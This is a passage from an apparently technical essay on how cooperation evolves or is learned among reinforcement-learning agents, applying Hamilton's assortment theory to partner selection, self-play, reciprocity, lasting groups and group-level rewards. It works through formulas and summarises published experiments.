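by − cx + τ[−x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x)].

Setting the slope to zero gives c = τ ln[(1 − x)/x], or

x = 1/(1 + e^(c/τ)).

With c = 0.1 and τ = 0.05, the agent still contributes about 12% of the time. The rate is 27% at τ = 0.1 and 0.005% at τ = 0.01. The benefit b does not appear in the formula, so the agent would contribute at the same rate even if its contribution were worth a hundred times as much to the partner.

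Q-learning can leave the same residual contributions. Under Boltzmann exploration, an agent chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where Q is the action's estimated value. If the estimates are accurate, the formula for x is the same. The ε-greedy method takes the action with the higher estimate but picks one at random with probability ε. This leaves contributions at ε/2, or 2.5% when ε is 0.05.

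A researcher can test whether contributing is only a residue of exploration by raising b while keeping c and τ fixed. If it is, contributing should not increase, and it should decrease when τ or ε is reduced.

### When agents share a network

Many systems use one network for every player in the game, so changing that network also changes the partner's behaviour. Whether training then takes the benefit into account depends on how the algorithm assigns credit.

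Suppose b = 3 and c = 1, and a single network plays both seats, contributing with probability x in each. Each seat's average reward is (b − c)x = 2x, so both would do best at x = 1. An ordinary policy gradient algorithm credits each seat's action with that seat's reward. The seats draw their actions independently, so one seat's action doesn't help predict the other's. On average, a seat therefore earns 1 point more when it defects, and the update reinforces defecting in both seats. If x falls from 0.5 to 0.4, each seat's average reward falls from 1 to 0.8, but neither seat's comparison of its own actions includes this loss.

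The outcome changes if the system scores whole networks. It can make a small random change to the network's weights, have the altered network play against copies of itself, and keep the change if the score improves. Because both players use the altered network, a change that raises x makes both contribute more, and the slope of the score with respect to x is b − c.

Between these cases, an altered network may meet its own copies only some of the time. If a fraction s of its partners carry the same alteration, its score has slope

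−c + sb,

which is positive when s exceeds 1/r. This is Hamilton's threshold for assortment, with s in place of F.

| How the algorithm scores contributing, with b = 3 and c = 1 | Slope |
|---|---|
| Each seat's action by that seat's own reward, even in self-play | −1 |
| A whole altered network, against unaltered partners | −1 |
| A whole altered network, with a quarter of its partners altered in the same way | −0.25 |
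| A whole altered network, with half of its partners altered in the same way | +0.5 |
| A whole altered network, against its own copies only | +2 |

Self-play can therefore act as complete assortment, but it does not always do so. When each network controls two of four players, F is 1/3 if the system scores or copies whole networks. If the system credits each player separately, the same arrangement does not help cooperation.

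Even with separate credit, a seat can benefit from contributing if its choice is correlated with its partner's. If the partner's probability of contributing is higher by d when the seat contributes, contributing changes the seat's reward by −c + db on average. Two copies that receive the same observation and use the same random numbers always choose the same action, so d is 1. A programmer could cause this accidentally by giving every copy the same random seed.

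Training may also link the players' rewards. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) defines self-play as playing only with copies of the policy being trained, and it gives each copy the average reward of all the copies. With this averaging, contributing in the two-player game adds (b − c)/2 to the reward credited to that action, so training favours it. Self-play results with averaged rewards therefore do not show what agents would learn from their own rewards.

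### What happens in randomly matched controls

Much of the evidence on independent learners comes from experiments on partner selection, which used random matching as a control. The best-known early example is *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019). Its payoffs are those of the two-player others-only game with c = 1 and r = 3, plus 1 point for each player. In every round, each of 20 Q-learning agents chose a partner after seeing every other agent's last action.

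At first nearly all the agents defected. After about 2,500 episodes they had learned to pick cooperative partners, mostly to exploit them. Retaliation against exploiters then spread, and after about 15,000 episodes a large majority of games ended in mutual cooperation. In the control, where pairs were random, agents quickly learned to defect and never developed a cooperative strategy. The results cover 14 runs.

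*Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) gave agents less information. Its 20 Q-learners played 20 rounds per episode and knew nothing about a new partner. After each round, either member of a pair could leave and join the pool of agents awaiting a random partner. Mutual cooperation rose to about 75% of outcomes after 5 million episodes. In the randomly matched control, agents quickly learned to defect, though probably not every time, because at the study's exploration setting an agent with accurate estimates would still cooperate about 23% of the time.

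Even in the cooperative population, most agents learned to defect when they first met a partner and to cooperate later if the pair stayed together. Cooperation thus failed in the round that most resembles Hamilton's model, though the resemblance is not exact because a first move could still affect whether the partner stayed. When the researchers let agents learn a separate policy for the second round as well, most agents defected in that round too, and mutual cooperation reached only about 60% after 10 million episodes.

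In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues examined how much agents need to know about potential partners. They trained 30 Q-learners with the same payoffs as Anastassacos and colleagues. When agents remembered only how others had treated them, less than 20% of games ended in mutual cooperation. The share rose to more than 40% when both members of a pair, not just the one that had chosen, updated their choice of partners after a game. Adding one randomly chosen observer to each game raised that share above 90%. They did not run a control with random matching, but cited the earlier finding of mutual defection.

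Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, varied the number of possible partners instead. Each of 32 Q-learners occupied a point on a graph and played random neighbours, seeing only the partner's last action. The benefit of cooperating was five times the cost. Son and colleagues generated 100 graphs of each of three types and ran the simulation on each graph for 100,000 rounds.

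In random graphs, most runs ended in complete mutual defection once the probability of a connection between two agents exceeded 0.2. An agent has about six possible partners at that level, so near-total defection did not require mixing across the whole pool. Agents cooperated more in sparser graphs. Son and colleagues suggest that agents with few neighbours meet the same strategy repeatedly, so a partner's response to their last action matters more. In graphs where agents had four neighbours on average, defection also increased as links became less local. The researchers attribute this to defection spreading faster across the population.

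They then let agents choose partners from the whole population. Mutual cooperation became common when agents knew only one another's last action, but fell below 30% when they also knew each partner's identity. Knowing identities let defectors learn to exploit particular agents, while each popular cooperator had to learn to resist several exploiters. When agents had records of the last five or ten actions, mutual cooperation exceeded 50% even with identities visible.

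| Experiment | Agents | With partner selection | With random partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anastassacos and colleagues | 20 | Large majority of games mutually cooperative | Lasting defection |
| Russell and colleagues, option to leave | 20 | About 75% mutual cooperation | Quick rise of defection |
| Leung and colleagues, one observer per game | 30 | Over 90% mutual cooperation | Not run |
| Son and colleagues | 32 | From below 30% to over 50% mutual cooperation, depending on information | Mostly complete mutual defection in dense graphs |

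The controls fit the predicted slope of −c, though they differ somewhat from Hamilton's model. All used pairs instead of larger groups, and agents could often see some of a partner's past. This visibility makes the defection more striking, since agents might have gained from a good reputation.

### Why choosing partners changes the outcome

In their policy gradient study, Russell and colleagues explain how partner selection can overcome the cost. A fixed rule in their model determines whether a pair stays together. Under a rule called Out-for-Tat, partners stay together only if both have just cooperated. Otherwise, each gets a new random partner.

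Suppose half the agents cooperate 90% of the time and the other half 10%. A random partner cooperates with probability 0.5, but one that has just cooperated does so again with probability 0.82. An agent that cooperates in the first round keeps its partner if the partner also cooperated, which happens half the time, and otherwise gets a random one. Its partner in the second round therefore cooperates with probability 0.66. An agent that defects in the first round always gets a random partner, who cooperates with probability 0.5.

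The difference, 0.16, is the variance of the agents' cooperation probabilities. For an episode of two rounds, the total effect of cooperating is

−2c + b·Var(x).

With c = 0.1, the effect is positive in this example if b exceeds 1.25. The variance of probabilities cannot exceed 0.25, so in any two-round episode r must be above 8 for the effect to be positive. Longer episodes can make cooperation worthwhile at lower benefits. If all agents have the same policy, the variance is zero and only the cost remains.

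The opposite rule, which keeps pairs together only if both defected, gives the same formula for two rounds. Under this rule, a defector often has to play another defector again, while a cooperator always gets a new partner.

Russell and colleagues tested the theory with 1,000 policy gradient agents over 30 runs, using b = 3 and c = 0.1. The agents' initial probabilities of cooperating varied around 50%. Defection took over both when agents always changed partners and when they always kept them. Under either selective rule, one cluster of agents learned to cooperate and another to defect. The initial variance was 0.05, slightly below the 0.067 that the formula requires, so chance differences in learning probably added the remaining variance.

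In another simulation, every agent began at exactly 50%. A cooperating cluster formed under Out-for-Tat when the researchers raised the learning rate, because larger random steps made the agents' policies differ. The speed of learning also mattered in *Co-Learning of Strategy and Structure Achieves Full Cooperation in Complex Networks* (Fan and colleagues, 2025), where agents learned both how to play and which links to keep. They reached full cooperation, but the outcome depended on how quickly links changed relative to strategies.

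### Q-learners that cooperate without choosing partners

Several studies report cooperation among Q-learners that cannot choose partners, but in most of them the same agents meet repeatedly. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* describes two players who always face each other and cooperate when they give enough weight to past experience and future rewards, often by repeating an action after a good result and changing it after a bad one. The review also cites a study of agents on a grid, where local interaction sustained cooperation only if agents both played and learned within overlapping neighbourhoods. Neither case tests random regrouping, because agents meet the same partners again and their present behaviour can affect how those partners act later.

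Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein (2025), in *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning*, found that cooperation never fell to zero among agents that observed only their own last action and payoff, however tempting defection became. The agents occupied a 100 by 100 grid and played with fixed neighbours.

The payoffs help to explain this. A player earned 1 from mutual cooperation and between 1 and 2 from exploiting a cooperator, but nothing against a defector. A player therefore lost nothing by cooperating with a defector, and the incentive to defect weakened as cooperators became rare. In the others-only game, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c whatever the partner does. Cooperation was also higher on emptier grids, partly because isolated agents had nobody to play with and chose at random.

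Geng and colleagues found that two Q-learners can cooperate in a one-shot game without remembering earlier play. The agents always face each other, start with the same high estimates for both actions, and explore with probability ε. They both mostly contribute as long as contributing has the higher estimate. Occasional exploratory defections earn high rewards, so the estimate for defecting slowly rises until it exceeds the estimate for contributing.

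Both agents then switch to defecting together. They now earn almost nothing from each other, so the estimate for defecting quickly collapses, while the estimate for contributing hardly changes because they seldom contribute. They soon switch back, and the cycle repeats. This keeps contributions high if

ε < 1 − √(c/b).

At r = 3, the limit is about 0.42. At r = 2 and ε = 0.1, contributing is the preferred action about 94% of the time.

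Geng and colleagues do not regard this as a true equilibrium, because each agent would still earn more by defecting. The agents misjudge the two actions because they explore too little. The effect also depends on both agents switching at the same time, much as if they shared a network. In a large, randomly matched pool, the cycle should break down, because agents' estimates would diverge and one agent's switch to defection would hardly affect how its next partners behaved.

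More exploration also removes this kind of cooperation but increases the residual cooperation caused by random actions. Varying the exploration rate ε in a randomly matched pool would therefore help distinguish the two.

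## How long groups last and what agents remember

Hamilton's groups dissolve after one round of reproduction, and their members act only once. Cooperation can spread in randomly formed groups if either condition changes. If a group stays together for more than one round of reproduction, cooperators end up surrounded by relatives. If the members play many rounds before they part, they can repay each other's contributions.

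### Groups that stay together for several generations

Fletcher and Zwick (2004) disputed the general view that strong altruism cannot evolve in randomly formed groups. They used algebra and simulations to show that altruists can become less common in the first generation after groups form, then more than recover in the second.

In a small example, pairs form at random in a population where half the individuals cooperate. They play the others-only game with r = 4, c = 1 and a baseline of 2 offspring. The offspring stay in their parents' group and play again with everyone there.

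| Founders of the group | Groups out of 4 | Members after one generation | Members after two generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 1 | 10 cooperators | 50 cooperators |
| One of each | 2 | 1 cooperator, 6 defectors | 1 cooperator, 16 defectors |
| Two defectors | 1 | 4 defectors | 8 defectors |
| Cooperators in the whole population | | 43% | 57% |

Cooperators fall from 50% to 43% if the groups mix after one generation, as in Hamilton's model, but rise to 57% if the groups mix after two. They rise even though their share keeps shrinking within groups that contain both cooperators and defectors. After the first generation, 10 of the 12 cooperators are in a group with no defectors, and that group then grows fivefold while the all-defector group doubles.

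Santos and Szathmáry replied that lasting groups only postpone the assortment that altruism needs, and that Hamilton's proof still holds for groups that last one generation. The example supports them, since assortment F is zero when the pairs form but about 0.71 in the second generation, well above the threshold of 1/r = 0.25. By then, 83% of an average cooperator's companions cooperate, compared with 12.5% of a defector's.

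Fletcher and Zwick also say that altruism needs positive assortment, but they argue that random groups can produce it even if altruists can't recognize or seek out one another. In the example, the assortment comes from kinship, because each group's members descend from two founders. They report that altruism can also increase when it starts out rare, when some individuals migrate, when no group may consist only of altruists, and when the model rules out kin selection.

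Bergstrom (2002), in *Evolution of Social Behavior*, explains such results by counting each founder's descendants at the time of mixing, without using assortment. After two generations in the example, a cooperator has 25 descendants if its partner was a cooperator and 1 if its partner was a defector. A defector has 16 with a cooperator and 4 with a defector. Cooperating is now the better choice with a cooperative partner, so the founders are in a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperators increase if they start above 25% of the population and decline if they start below it.

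Bergstrom also describes a general result that Dan Cohen and Ilan Eshel proved in 1976 for a game played by the whole group. If groups last long enough, a population of all cooperators is stable, and so is a population of all defectors, even when each contribution is a net loss to the contributor. A single defector's descendants eventually take over a group of cooperators, but their growth then slows, so the defector ends up with fewer descendants than if it had cooperated.

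### Why timing matters

Rare cooperators fail in the example because a lone cooperator leaves only one offspring per generation, so it never has a relative to help. If cooperating reduced its number of offspring by less, it would leave several, and they would help each other from the second generation on.

Suppose four founders start each group, every family doubles each generation, and c is very small. A lone cooperator has no relatives among its companions in the first generation. Relatives make up one in seven of its descendants' companions in the second generation and one in five in the third. Cooperators can spread from a very small share if r times the average of these fractions over the group's lifetime exceeds 1. That requires r above 14 if groups last two generations, 8.75 if they last three and about 6.2 if they last five. The calculation assumes that groups can grow freely and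 that larger groups send more offspring to the common pool.

When altruists sacrifice more, waiting longer before regrouping eventually stops helping. Cooper and Wallace (2001), in *Group Selection and the Evolution of Altruism*, simulated 100 groups that began with two to ten members, half of them altruists on average. In their main simulations, each individual had a 1% chance per generation of changing type, so no group could stay purely altruistic. The share of altruists first fell and then, at some settings, rose back above one half before falling again.

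Altruism could therefore survive only if the groups mixed within a certain window of time. If they mixed too early, the altruistic groups had not yet outgrown the others, and if they mixed too late, defectors had already taken over the altruistic groups. The window was wider when the benefit was larger relative to the cost, and narrower when groups were larger. At some settings there was no window. With repeated mixing at suitable intervals, altruists and defectors could coexist indefinitely. The simulations address how altruism survives but not how it originates, because altruists started as half the population and a lone altruist left no offspring.

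### When training has lasting groups

A training system has this feature if it copies agents within a group at least once before it mixes the groups. For example, a developer might run population-based training on many machines, with a few agents on each, and only occasionally shuffle agents between machines. Distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another, could have a similar effect if agents imitate only members of their own group.

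For cooperation to arise, more successful groups must supply more of the agents for the next round of grouping. If agents are only copied within groups, they are compared only with members of their own group, and defectors win. A fixed number of places on each machine weakens the advantage of cooperative groups, because they cannot grow until the shuffle.

The DeepMind system of Wang and colleagues did not have lasting groups of this kind, since it drew new players after every episode. Longer episodes would not have changed that, because agents do not reproduce during a game. Agents that learn only from their own rewards also do not become copies of their groupmates, however long they stay together. Long episodes do give agents time to respond to each other.

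### Repaying a contribution

The simplest way to respond is tit-for-tat, a strategy for two players that contributes in the first round and then copies whatever the partner did in the previous one. Suppose that after each round another follows with probability w. Against tit-for-tat, contributing costs c now and brings a benefit of rc in the next round, if there is one. Contributing is worthwhile when wrc exceeds c, or

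w > 1/r.

This is Hamilton's threshold for assortment with w in place of F. At r = 3, games need to last more than 1.5 rounds on average. The uncertain ending matters because a player who knows which round is the last has no reason to contribute in it. If both players know this, neither has a reason to contribute in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Now suppose that a share q of a large pool plays tit-for-tat, the rest always defect, and pairs form at random for episodes that average T rounds. In the first round, both types receive the same amount on average, and only the reciprocators pay c. After that, contributions continue only between two reciprocators, each of whom gains (r − 1)c per round. Reciprocators therefore earn more than defectors if

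q > 1/[(r − 1)(T − 1)].

With r = 3, agents that reciprocate need to start above 5.6% of the pool for 10-round episodes and above 0.5% for 100-round episodes. Reciprocity therefore makes it much easier for cooperation to arise in pairs, but only if enough agents reciprocate at the start.

Learning agents face a version of the same difficulty. If a contribution raises the partner's probability of contributing in the next round by d, and has no later effects, it is worth −c + drc to the contributor. Untrained partners do not respond to what an agent does, so d starts near zero and training initially discourages contributing. By the time an agent might have learned to reciprocate, its partners may have stopped contributing.

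### Why larger groups are harder

In a larger group, a reciprocator cannot single out the defector by withdrawing. When it withdraws in the game with five players and tripled contributions, the other three members each lose as much as the defector does, even if all three have contributed every time.

Consider a strict reciprocator that contributes in the first round and continues only while everyone else does. Cooperation then lasts only in groups made up entirely of reciprocators. A reciprocator's n − 1 companions are all reciprocators with probability qⁿ⁻¹, so its average advantage over a defector is

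−c + (T − 1)(r − 1)cqⁿ⁻¹.

The table gives the starting share that reciprocators must exceed when r = 3.

| Group size | Episodes of 10 rounds | Episodes of 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 49% | 27% |
| 10 | 73% | 56% |

If reciprocators are 1% of the pool, a reciprocator's partner in a pair is also a reciprocator one time in 100, but its four partners in a group of five are all reciprocators only one time in 100 million. A more tolerant reciprocator, which keeps contributing as long as enough others do, would find suitable groups more often, but defectors in those groups could then benefit from its contributions for the whole episode without contributing themselves.

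*Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* (Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha, 2012) analyses this tolerant strategy in a repeated others-only game. Altruists contribute in the first round, and in later rounds only if at least a certain fraction of the group contributed in the previous one, so they do not need to recognize individuals. If that fraction is 1/r, roughly the point where contributors break even, an altruist would always earn more over its lifetime by becoming a defector, so the strategy is strongly altruistic even when payoffs from all rounds are counted.

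In this model, a random fraction of individuals moves to other groups each generation and the rest stay where they were born. Relatedness within groups makes altruists more likely to be grouped with other altruists. The table shows how much relatedness rare altruists need, using the paper's formula for large groups and weak selection with r = 3. The last column converts that relatedness into the share of individuals that can move each generation in groups of 50.

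| Average rounds per lifetime | Relatedness needed | Share that can move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.18 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.11 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 13% |

Repetition helps because relatives are spread unevenly across groups. By chance, a few groups contain many altruists, and cooperation in those groups continues for hundreds of rounds. In all other groups, altruists stop cooperating after one round and lose only c.

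Some relatedness is still necessary. If everyone moves every generation, groups are temporary and random, and Schonmann and colleagues note that strong altruism then fails. More rounds cannot change this, because an agent with the same companions would still earn more over the whole episode by defecting.

Strict reciprocators can succeed under random grouping because they are not strong altruists in this sense. In a group of reciprocators, an agent that stopped contributing would lose everyone else's contributions for the rest of the episode, so contributing serves its own interest. When episodes have many rounds, Hamilton's result has to be applied to an agent's total payoff from the episode, because a contribution that is a pure loss in its own round may still increase that total.

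### Agents that infer what their partner will do

Unlike tit-for-tat, which is a fixed rule, a neural network with memory can learn during an episode how its partner behaves and adjust to it. Researchers call this in-context learning because the network's weights don't change. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google found that this ability can lead self-interested agents to cooperate (*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, 2026).

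Their agents played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the two-player others-only game with c = 1 and r = 2. Each agent faced another learning agent in half of its episodes and a fixed player in the other half. The fixed player's strategy consisted of five randomly drawn probabilities of contributing, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Agents could identify which kind of partner they had only from its moves.

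Agents came to cooperate with other learners under both training methods the researchers tried. One method was a standard actor–critic algorithm, and the other trained a network to predict the course of a game and used it to simulate 15 rounds ahead. The results cover ten random seeds.

Two control experiments ended in mutual defection. In one, the agents were told at the start of each episode whether they faced another learner or a fixed player, and which fixed player it was. In the other, each agent trained only against another learner. The actor–critic version of this second control isolates the effect of the fixed players, because only the pool of opponents changed. The version for the prediction-based method does not, because it also changed the games used for initial training.

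Weis and colleagues traced the cooperation to three steps:

- An agent trained only against the fixed players learned to identify its partner during the episode and switch to the most profitable response.
- A new agent trained against a frozen copy of that first agent learned to extort it, which means making cooperation the partner's best option while keeping more than an equal share of the gains.
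- When two extortionate agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards contributing, first within episodes and then through changes to their weights.

The fixed players matter because some of them reward contributions. If a fixed player reacted only to its partner's last move, contributing would be worthwhile when it raised that player's probability of contributing by more than c/b, or one half. With randomly drawn probabilities, one such player in eight would meet this condition. A learner therefore benefits from testing how its partner responds. It would have little reason to do this with untrained learners.

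The third step was less reliable with the actor–critic algorithm. Two extortionate agents at first moved towards cooperation, but in some of the five runs they later returned to defection, which the researchers attribute to unstable training. All the games had two players, and half the partners did not learn. The experiment shows that a varied pool can start cooperation between learners that meet for one long episode. It provides no evidence that a pool made up only of learners would start cooperating by itself, and the second control suggests it would not.

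Designers can also build reciprocity into an agent. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, gave an agent a model that predicts how its partner will respond to each possible action. The agent learns a cooperative policy, which adds an estimate of the partner's payoff to its own, and a hostile policy, which subtracts that estimate. It switches between them depending on how the partner behaves. One such agent could induce cooperation in a standard learner that would otherwise have defected. The agent sees only its own reward, but it was designed to take the partner's payoff into account, so the result does not show cooperation arising from self-interest alone. Morri and colleagues limited the method to two players so that the agent can tell who defected.

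Better inference does not always help cooperation. According to *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026), two agents that both infer each other's intentions can fall into lasting hostility after actions go wrong by accident. One agent mistakes an error for hostility and retaliates, and the other correctly recognizes the retaliation as deliberate and retaliates too. The same errors caused only temporary disruption against a fixed tit-for-tat player, because that player has no beliefs that could change.

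A longer memory can also reduce cooperation. In one of the social dilemmas in *The Memory Curse* (2026), the language model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when shown one past round and 25% when shown 80. Gemma-3-12B cooperated about 100% of the time at every history length. Both models were tested without explicit reasoning, a setting in which results varied widely between runs.

### Is reciprocity a form of assortment?

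Whether any of these agents cooperate "without assortment" depends on how assortment is defined. Hamilton's condition is usually about who meets whom. Fletcher and Doebeli (2009), in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, argue that the important association is between carrying a gene for altruism and receiving help, whether or not the helper carries the same gene or the partners met by chance.

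They illustrate this with an imaginary population of bacteria in which either of two genes, A or B, makes its carrier produce a helpful enzyme. An experimenter always pairs carriers of A with carriers of B and pairs defectors with each other. Carriers of A never help other carriers of A, yet both genes spread because their carriers receive help and defectors do not.

Fletcher and Doebeli count tit-for-tat as assortment for the same reason. Suppose half of a randomly paired pool plays tit-for-tat for ten rounds and the other half always defects. Half of everyone's partners are reciprocators, so F is zero. But a reciprocator receives five contributions per episode on average, while a defector receives only half a contribution, because reciprocators contribute to defectors only in the first round. The population is therefore strongly assorted by Fletcher and Doebeli's definition.

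The broad definition unites theories that biologists often treat as rivals, since kinship, lasting neighbourhoods and reciprocity all direct help towards those who give it. The authors acknowledge that the definition does not identify which mechanism is responsible. It also makes Hamilton's conclusion true almost by arithmetic, because cooperators who give something up to help others, and receive no more help than defectors do, must end up with less.

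The narrower definition is more useful for training experiments because it separates what the matchmaker does from what the agents do. Random matchmaking in a large pool keeps F near zero but does not prevent reciprocity. To exclude reciprocity too, a researcher could limit episodes to one round and hide partners' past behaviour. In longer episodes, the researcher could compare how many contributions cooperators and defectors receive. If the numbers differ even though F is zero, the agents are responding to each other.

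The rule against punishment does not exclude reciprocity either, because an agent that withdraws cooperation saves its own reward instead of sacrificing it. Withdrawal can still be a powerful deterrent, and many researchers call it punishment. It is the only sanction available in a two-action prisoner's dilemma. The hostile policy of Morri and colleagues goes further, because it gives weight to the partner's loss. In a game with more actions, an agent following that policy could sacrifice reward to harm its partner, which would be punishment in the strict sense.

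### Withdrawal among strangers

Reciprocity can work even if the same two players never meet again. In 1992, the economist Michihiro Kandori showed that a finite population of anonymous, randomly matched players can sustain cooperation if defection is contagious. Each player cooperates until a partner defects, then defects against all later partners, who do the same in turn.

In a pool of 50 agents that form new pairs every round, a single defection would spread to nearly everyone in about eight rounds. The first defector saves c once but soon finds few partners willing to contribute. Players who care enough about future payoffs therefore prefer to cooperate, as long as the payoffs also give a victim reason to defect in turn rather than keep contributing to contain the spread.

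This arrangement is fragile, because one accidental defection can end cooperation throughout the pool. It also requires agents to carry their experience from one partner to the next and to value rewards that arrive several partners later. A system that clears an agent's memory after each episode and credits its actions only with that episode's rewards meets neither requirement. An agent could still spread defection through changes to its weights, but its training would not connect the later drop in rewards with the defection that caused it.

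## Rewarding or selecting the whole group

Most of the systems described so far score each agent separately. A designer can instead give every member of a group the group's total. In both public goods games, a contribution raises the total, and with it every member's reward, by

c(r − 1).

Contributing then raises an agent's reward whenever r is above 1, even if a matchmaker draws the groups at random.

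In the five-player others-only game with r = 3, c = 1 and three contributors, a contributor that stops raises its own payoff from 0.5 to 1.5 but lowers the group's total from 6 to 4. An agent that receives the total therefore loses 2 by stopping. The whole-group game has the same totals, so the difference between strong and weak altruism no longer affects what agents learn. Contributing adds 2 to the total whatever the other members do, so even a lone contributor among defectors benefits, which solves the problem of origination.

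Designers can also share rewards partially. If an agent receives its own payoff plus a fraction w of the other members' payoffs, contributing changes its reward by −c + wrc, which is positive when w exceeds 1/r. This is Hamilton's threshold for assortment, with w in place of F. Designers can instead combine an agent's own payoff with the group's average. In the five-player game, contributing then raises the agent's reward only if the average has more than 5/7 of the weight. This leaves less than 2/7 for the agent's own payoff, the same limit found earlier for λ in competition within groups. A reward based only on the group corresponds to λ = 0.

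### The credit problem

The drawback of a group reward is that it also depends on the other members' choices. Suppose each of the other four members contributes half the time. Their choices then give the total a standard deviation of 2 points, as much as the agent's own contribution adds. The agent might contribute in one game along with one other member, for a total of 4, and defect in the next while three others contribute, for a total of 6, so defecting would look better based on these two games.

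The problem grows with the size of the group. The table again assumes that the other members contribute half the time.

| Group size | Chance that a game in which the agent contributes has a lower total than one in which it defects | Games needed to estimate the effect of contributing to within half its size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 4 |
| 5 | 14% | 16 |
| 20 | 31% | 76 |
| 50 | 38% | 196 |

These figures are the same for any r above 1, because the effect of contributing and the noise are both proportional to c(r − 1). The noise slows learning but doesn't change its average direction. Any baseline has to come from other games, because all members get the same reward and subtracting their average would leave zero.

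A group reward is not always noisier than an individual one. In the two-player game with b = 3 and c = 0.1, an agent needs about four games to measure the gain of 2.9 in the total, but 3,600 to measure the cost of 0.1 from its own reward with the same relative accuracy. In larger others-only games, however, an agent's own reward becomes less noisy because its companions' contributions average out, while the total becomes noisier.

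In a one-shot game, a designer can remove the noise from the group reward by subtracting the total the group would have earned if the agent had defected. In the five-player game, this leaves 2 for a contributor and 0 for a defector. Li and colleagues' method of assigning credit between two language models works similarly. In longer games, the other agents may react to a contribution, so the designer has to replay the game without it or estimate what would have happened.

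### Copying agents by their group's score

Selection can also use group totals, with a group's total determining how many copies it supplies and each member equally likely to be copied. In the earlier example with groups of four, r = 5 and c = 0.1, cooperators then rise from 50% of the population to about 52.1% in one generation. In Hamilton's model they fall to 47.9%.

Copying by group score also has a credit problem, because a defector in a good group gets the same score as the cooperators. Suppose a system copies every member of the best of ten groups of five, and each agent has a 50% chance of being a cooperator. About 60% of the time, the best group has exactly one defector, and the system copies it along with the four cooperators.

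Averaging each agent's group scores over many random groups reduces this problem. In a pool of 50 playing the five-player game, the groups that a cooperator joins earn about 1.84 points more on average than those a defector joins. The difference is slightly less than 2 because a cooperator has one fewer cooperator among its possible partners than a defector does. If the whole pool is a single group, the difference is zero and selection can't favor either type.

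Some developers already use group scores where no conflict of interest exists. *C-Evolve* evolves prompts for language models in separate populations, then forms groups with prompts from different populations. Each group answers by majority vote, and the algorithm selects prompts by a score based on this voting. A prompt can therefore be selected because it complements others, even if it is not the best on its own.

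Agents might also choose whose success to copy. *When groups attract* (2026) studies populations that can imitate successful individuals, successful groups or a combination of the two. In one part of the study, models from six families, including Claude, GPT and Gemini, chose among these rules. They favoured the combined rule, even when given the role of contributor or non-contributor. Models prompted with an individual-oriented identity were on average the least likely to contribute to a public goods game. These results are evidence about how instructions affect a model's choices, but not about which rule would spread through selection.

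### Evolving rewards in Cleanup and Harvest

Wang and colleagues ran the closest early test of group scoring in randomly drawn groups. Five agents from the pool of 50 described earlier played in each episode. Besides Cleanup, the agents played Harvest, in which apples grow back faster if other apples remain nearby and stop growing where none are left. Each agent gains by picking quickly, but if all five do so, they soon strip the map and collect only about 400 apples in total.

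In most versions of the experiment, each agent had a small reward network in addition to its policy. This network took in the recent rewards of all five players, with an apple's influence halving about every 27 steps. It produced an extra reward, which the learning algorithm added to the agent's points from the game. Depending on its weights, a reward network could make an agent learn as if it benefited when others ate.

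Learning changed only the policy. The reward networks changed only by evolution, which copied them and occasionally made small random changes to their weights. Selection counted only points from the game, so a network gained no advantage just by producing large extra rewards.

The researchers compared two ways of evolving these networks:

- With individual reward networks, each agent had its own, and both its policy and its reward network spread according to the agent's own score.
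- With shared reward networks, the system kept a separate population of them, drew one for each episode and gave it to all five players. The group's total score determined which reward networks spread, while policies still spread according to individual scores.

A control used ordinary population-based training with no reward network. The table gives the results for random and assortative matchmaking.

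| Matchmaking | Reward network | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Total reward near 0 | Total reward about 400 |
| Random | Individual | No better than the control | Moderately better than the control |
| Assortative | None | Same as the control | Same as the control |
| Assortative | Individual | Very high | Very high |
| Random | Shared | As high as assortative with individual networks | As high as assortative with individual networks |

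The first two rows fit the prediction for random groups. Evolution could have produced reward networks that encouraged cleaning, but agents with these networks would have scored lower than agents that left the cleaning to others. The moderate improvement in Harvest makes sense because an agent that leaves some apples on a tree can return later and benefit from its own restraint.

Assortative matchmaking made no difference without reward networks, although cooperators can spread when assortment exceeds Hamilton's threshold. Learning probably removed cooperation before selection could favour it. Every agent kept adjusting its policy to earn itself more points, and cleaning earned none. The matchmaker could rank agents by how much they cleaned, but it had no lasting cooperators to group together. An inherited reward network solves this problem because it keeps affecting what the agent learns.

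The assortative matchmaker's measure of cooperation was also less convincing in Harvest than in Cleanup. In Harvest, it ranked agents as more cooperative the further their scores fell below the players' average, so an agent that was simply bad at finding apples would count as cooperative.

### What the shared networks learned

The shared reward networks performed as well as a reward that Hughes and colleagues designed by hand in 2018 to penalize unequal outcomes. Wang and colleagues also tried a version that used each player's predicted future reward in place of its recent rewards. It usually did worse and was less stable, probably because it depended on good predictions, which agents lack early in training.

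The two games produced different reward networks. Each network had two internal units, and in Cleanup the weight on one of them evolved to near zero. The researchers conclude that a simple rule, giving an agent extra reward when others were rewarded, was enough in that game. In Harvest, the two weights became large and opposite in sign, which may have discouraged agents from picking too much.

Policies continued to spread by individual score, which should have favoured agents that left the cleaning to others. Cooperation lasted anyway, probably because a copied policy went on learning with whichever shared reward network it received in each new episode. If that network rewarded helping, training would have pushed a policy that had spread by free-riding back towards cleaning.

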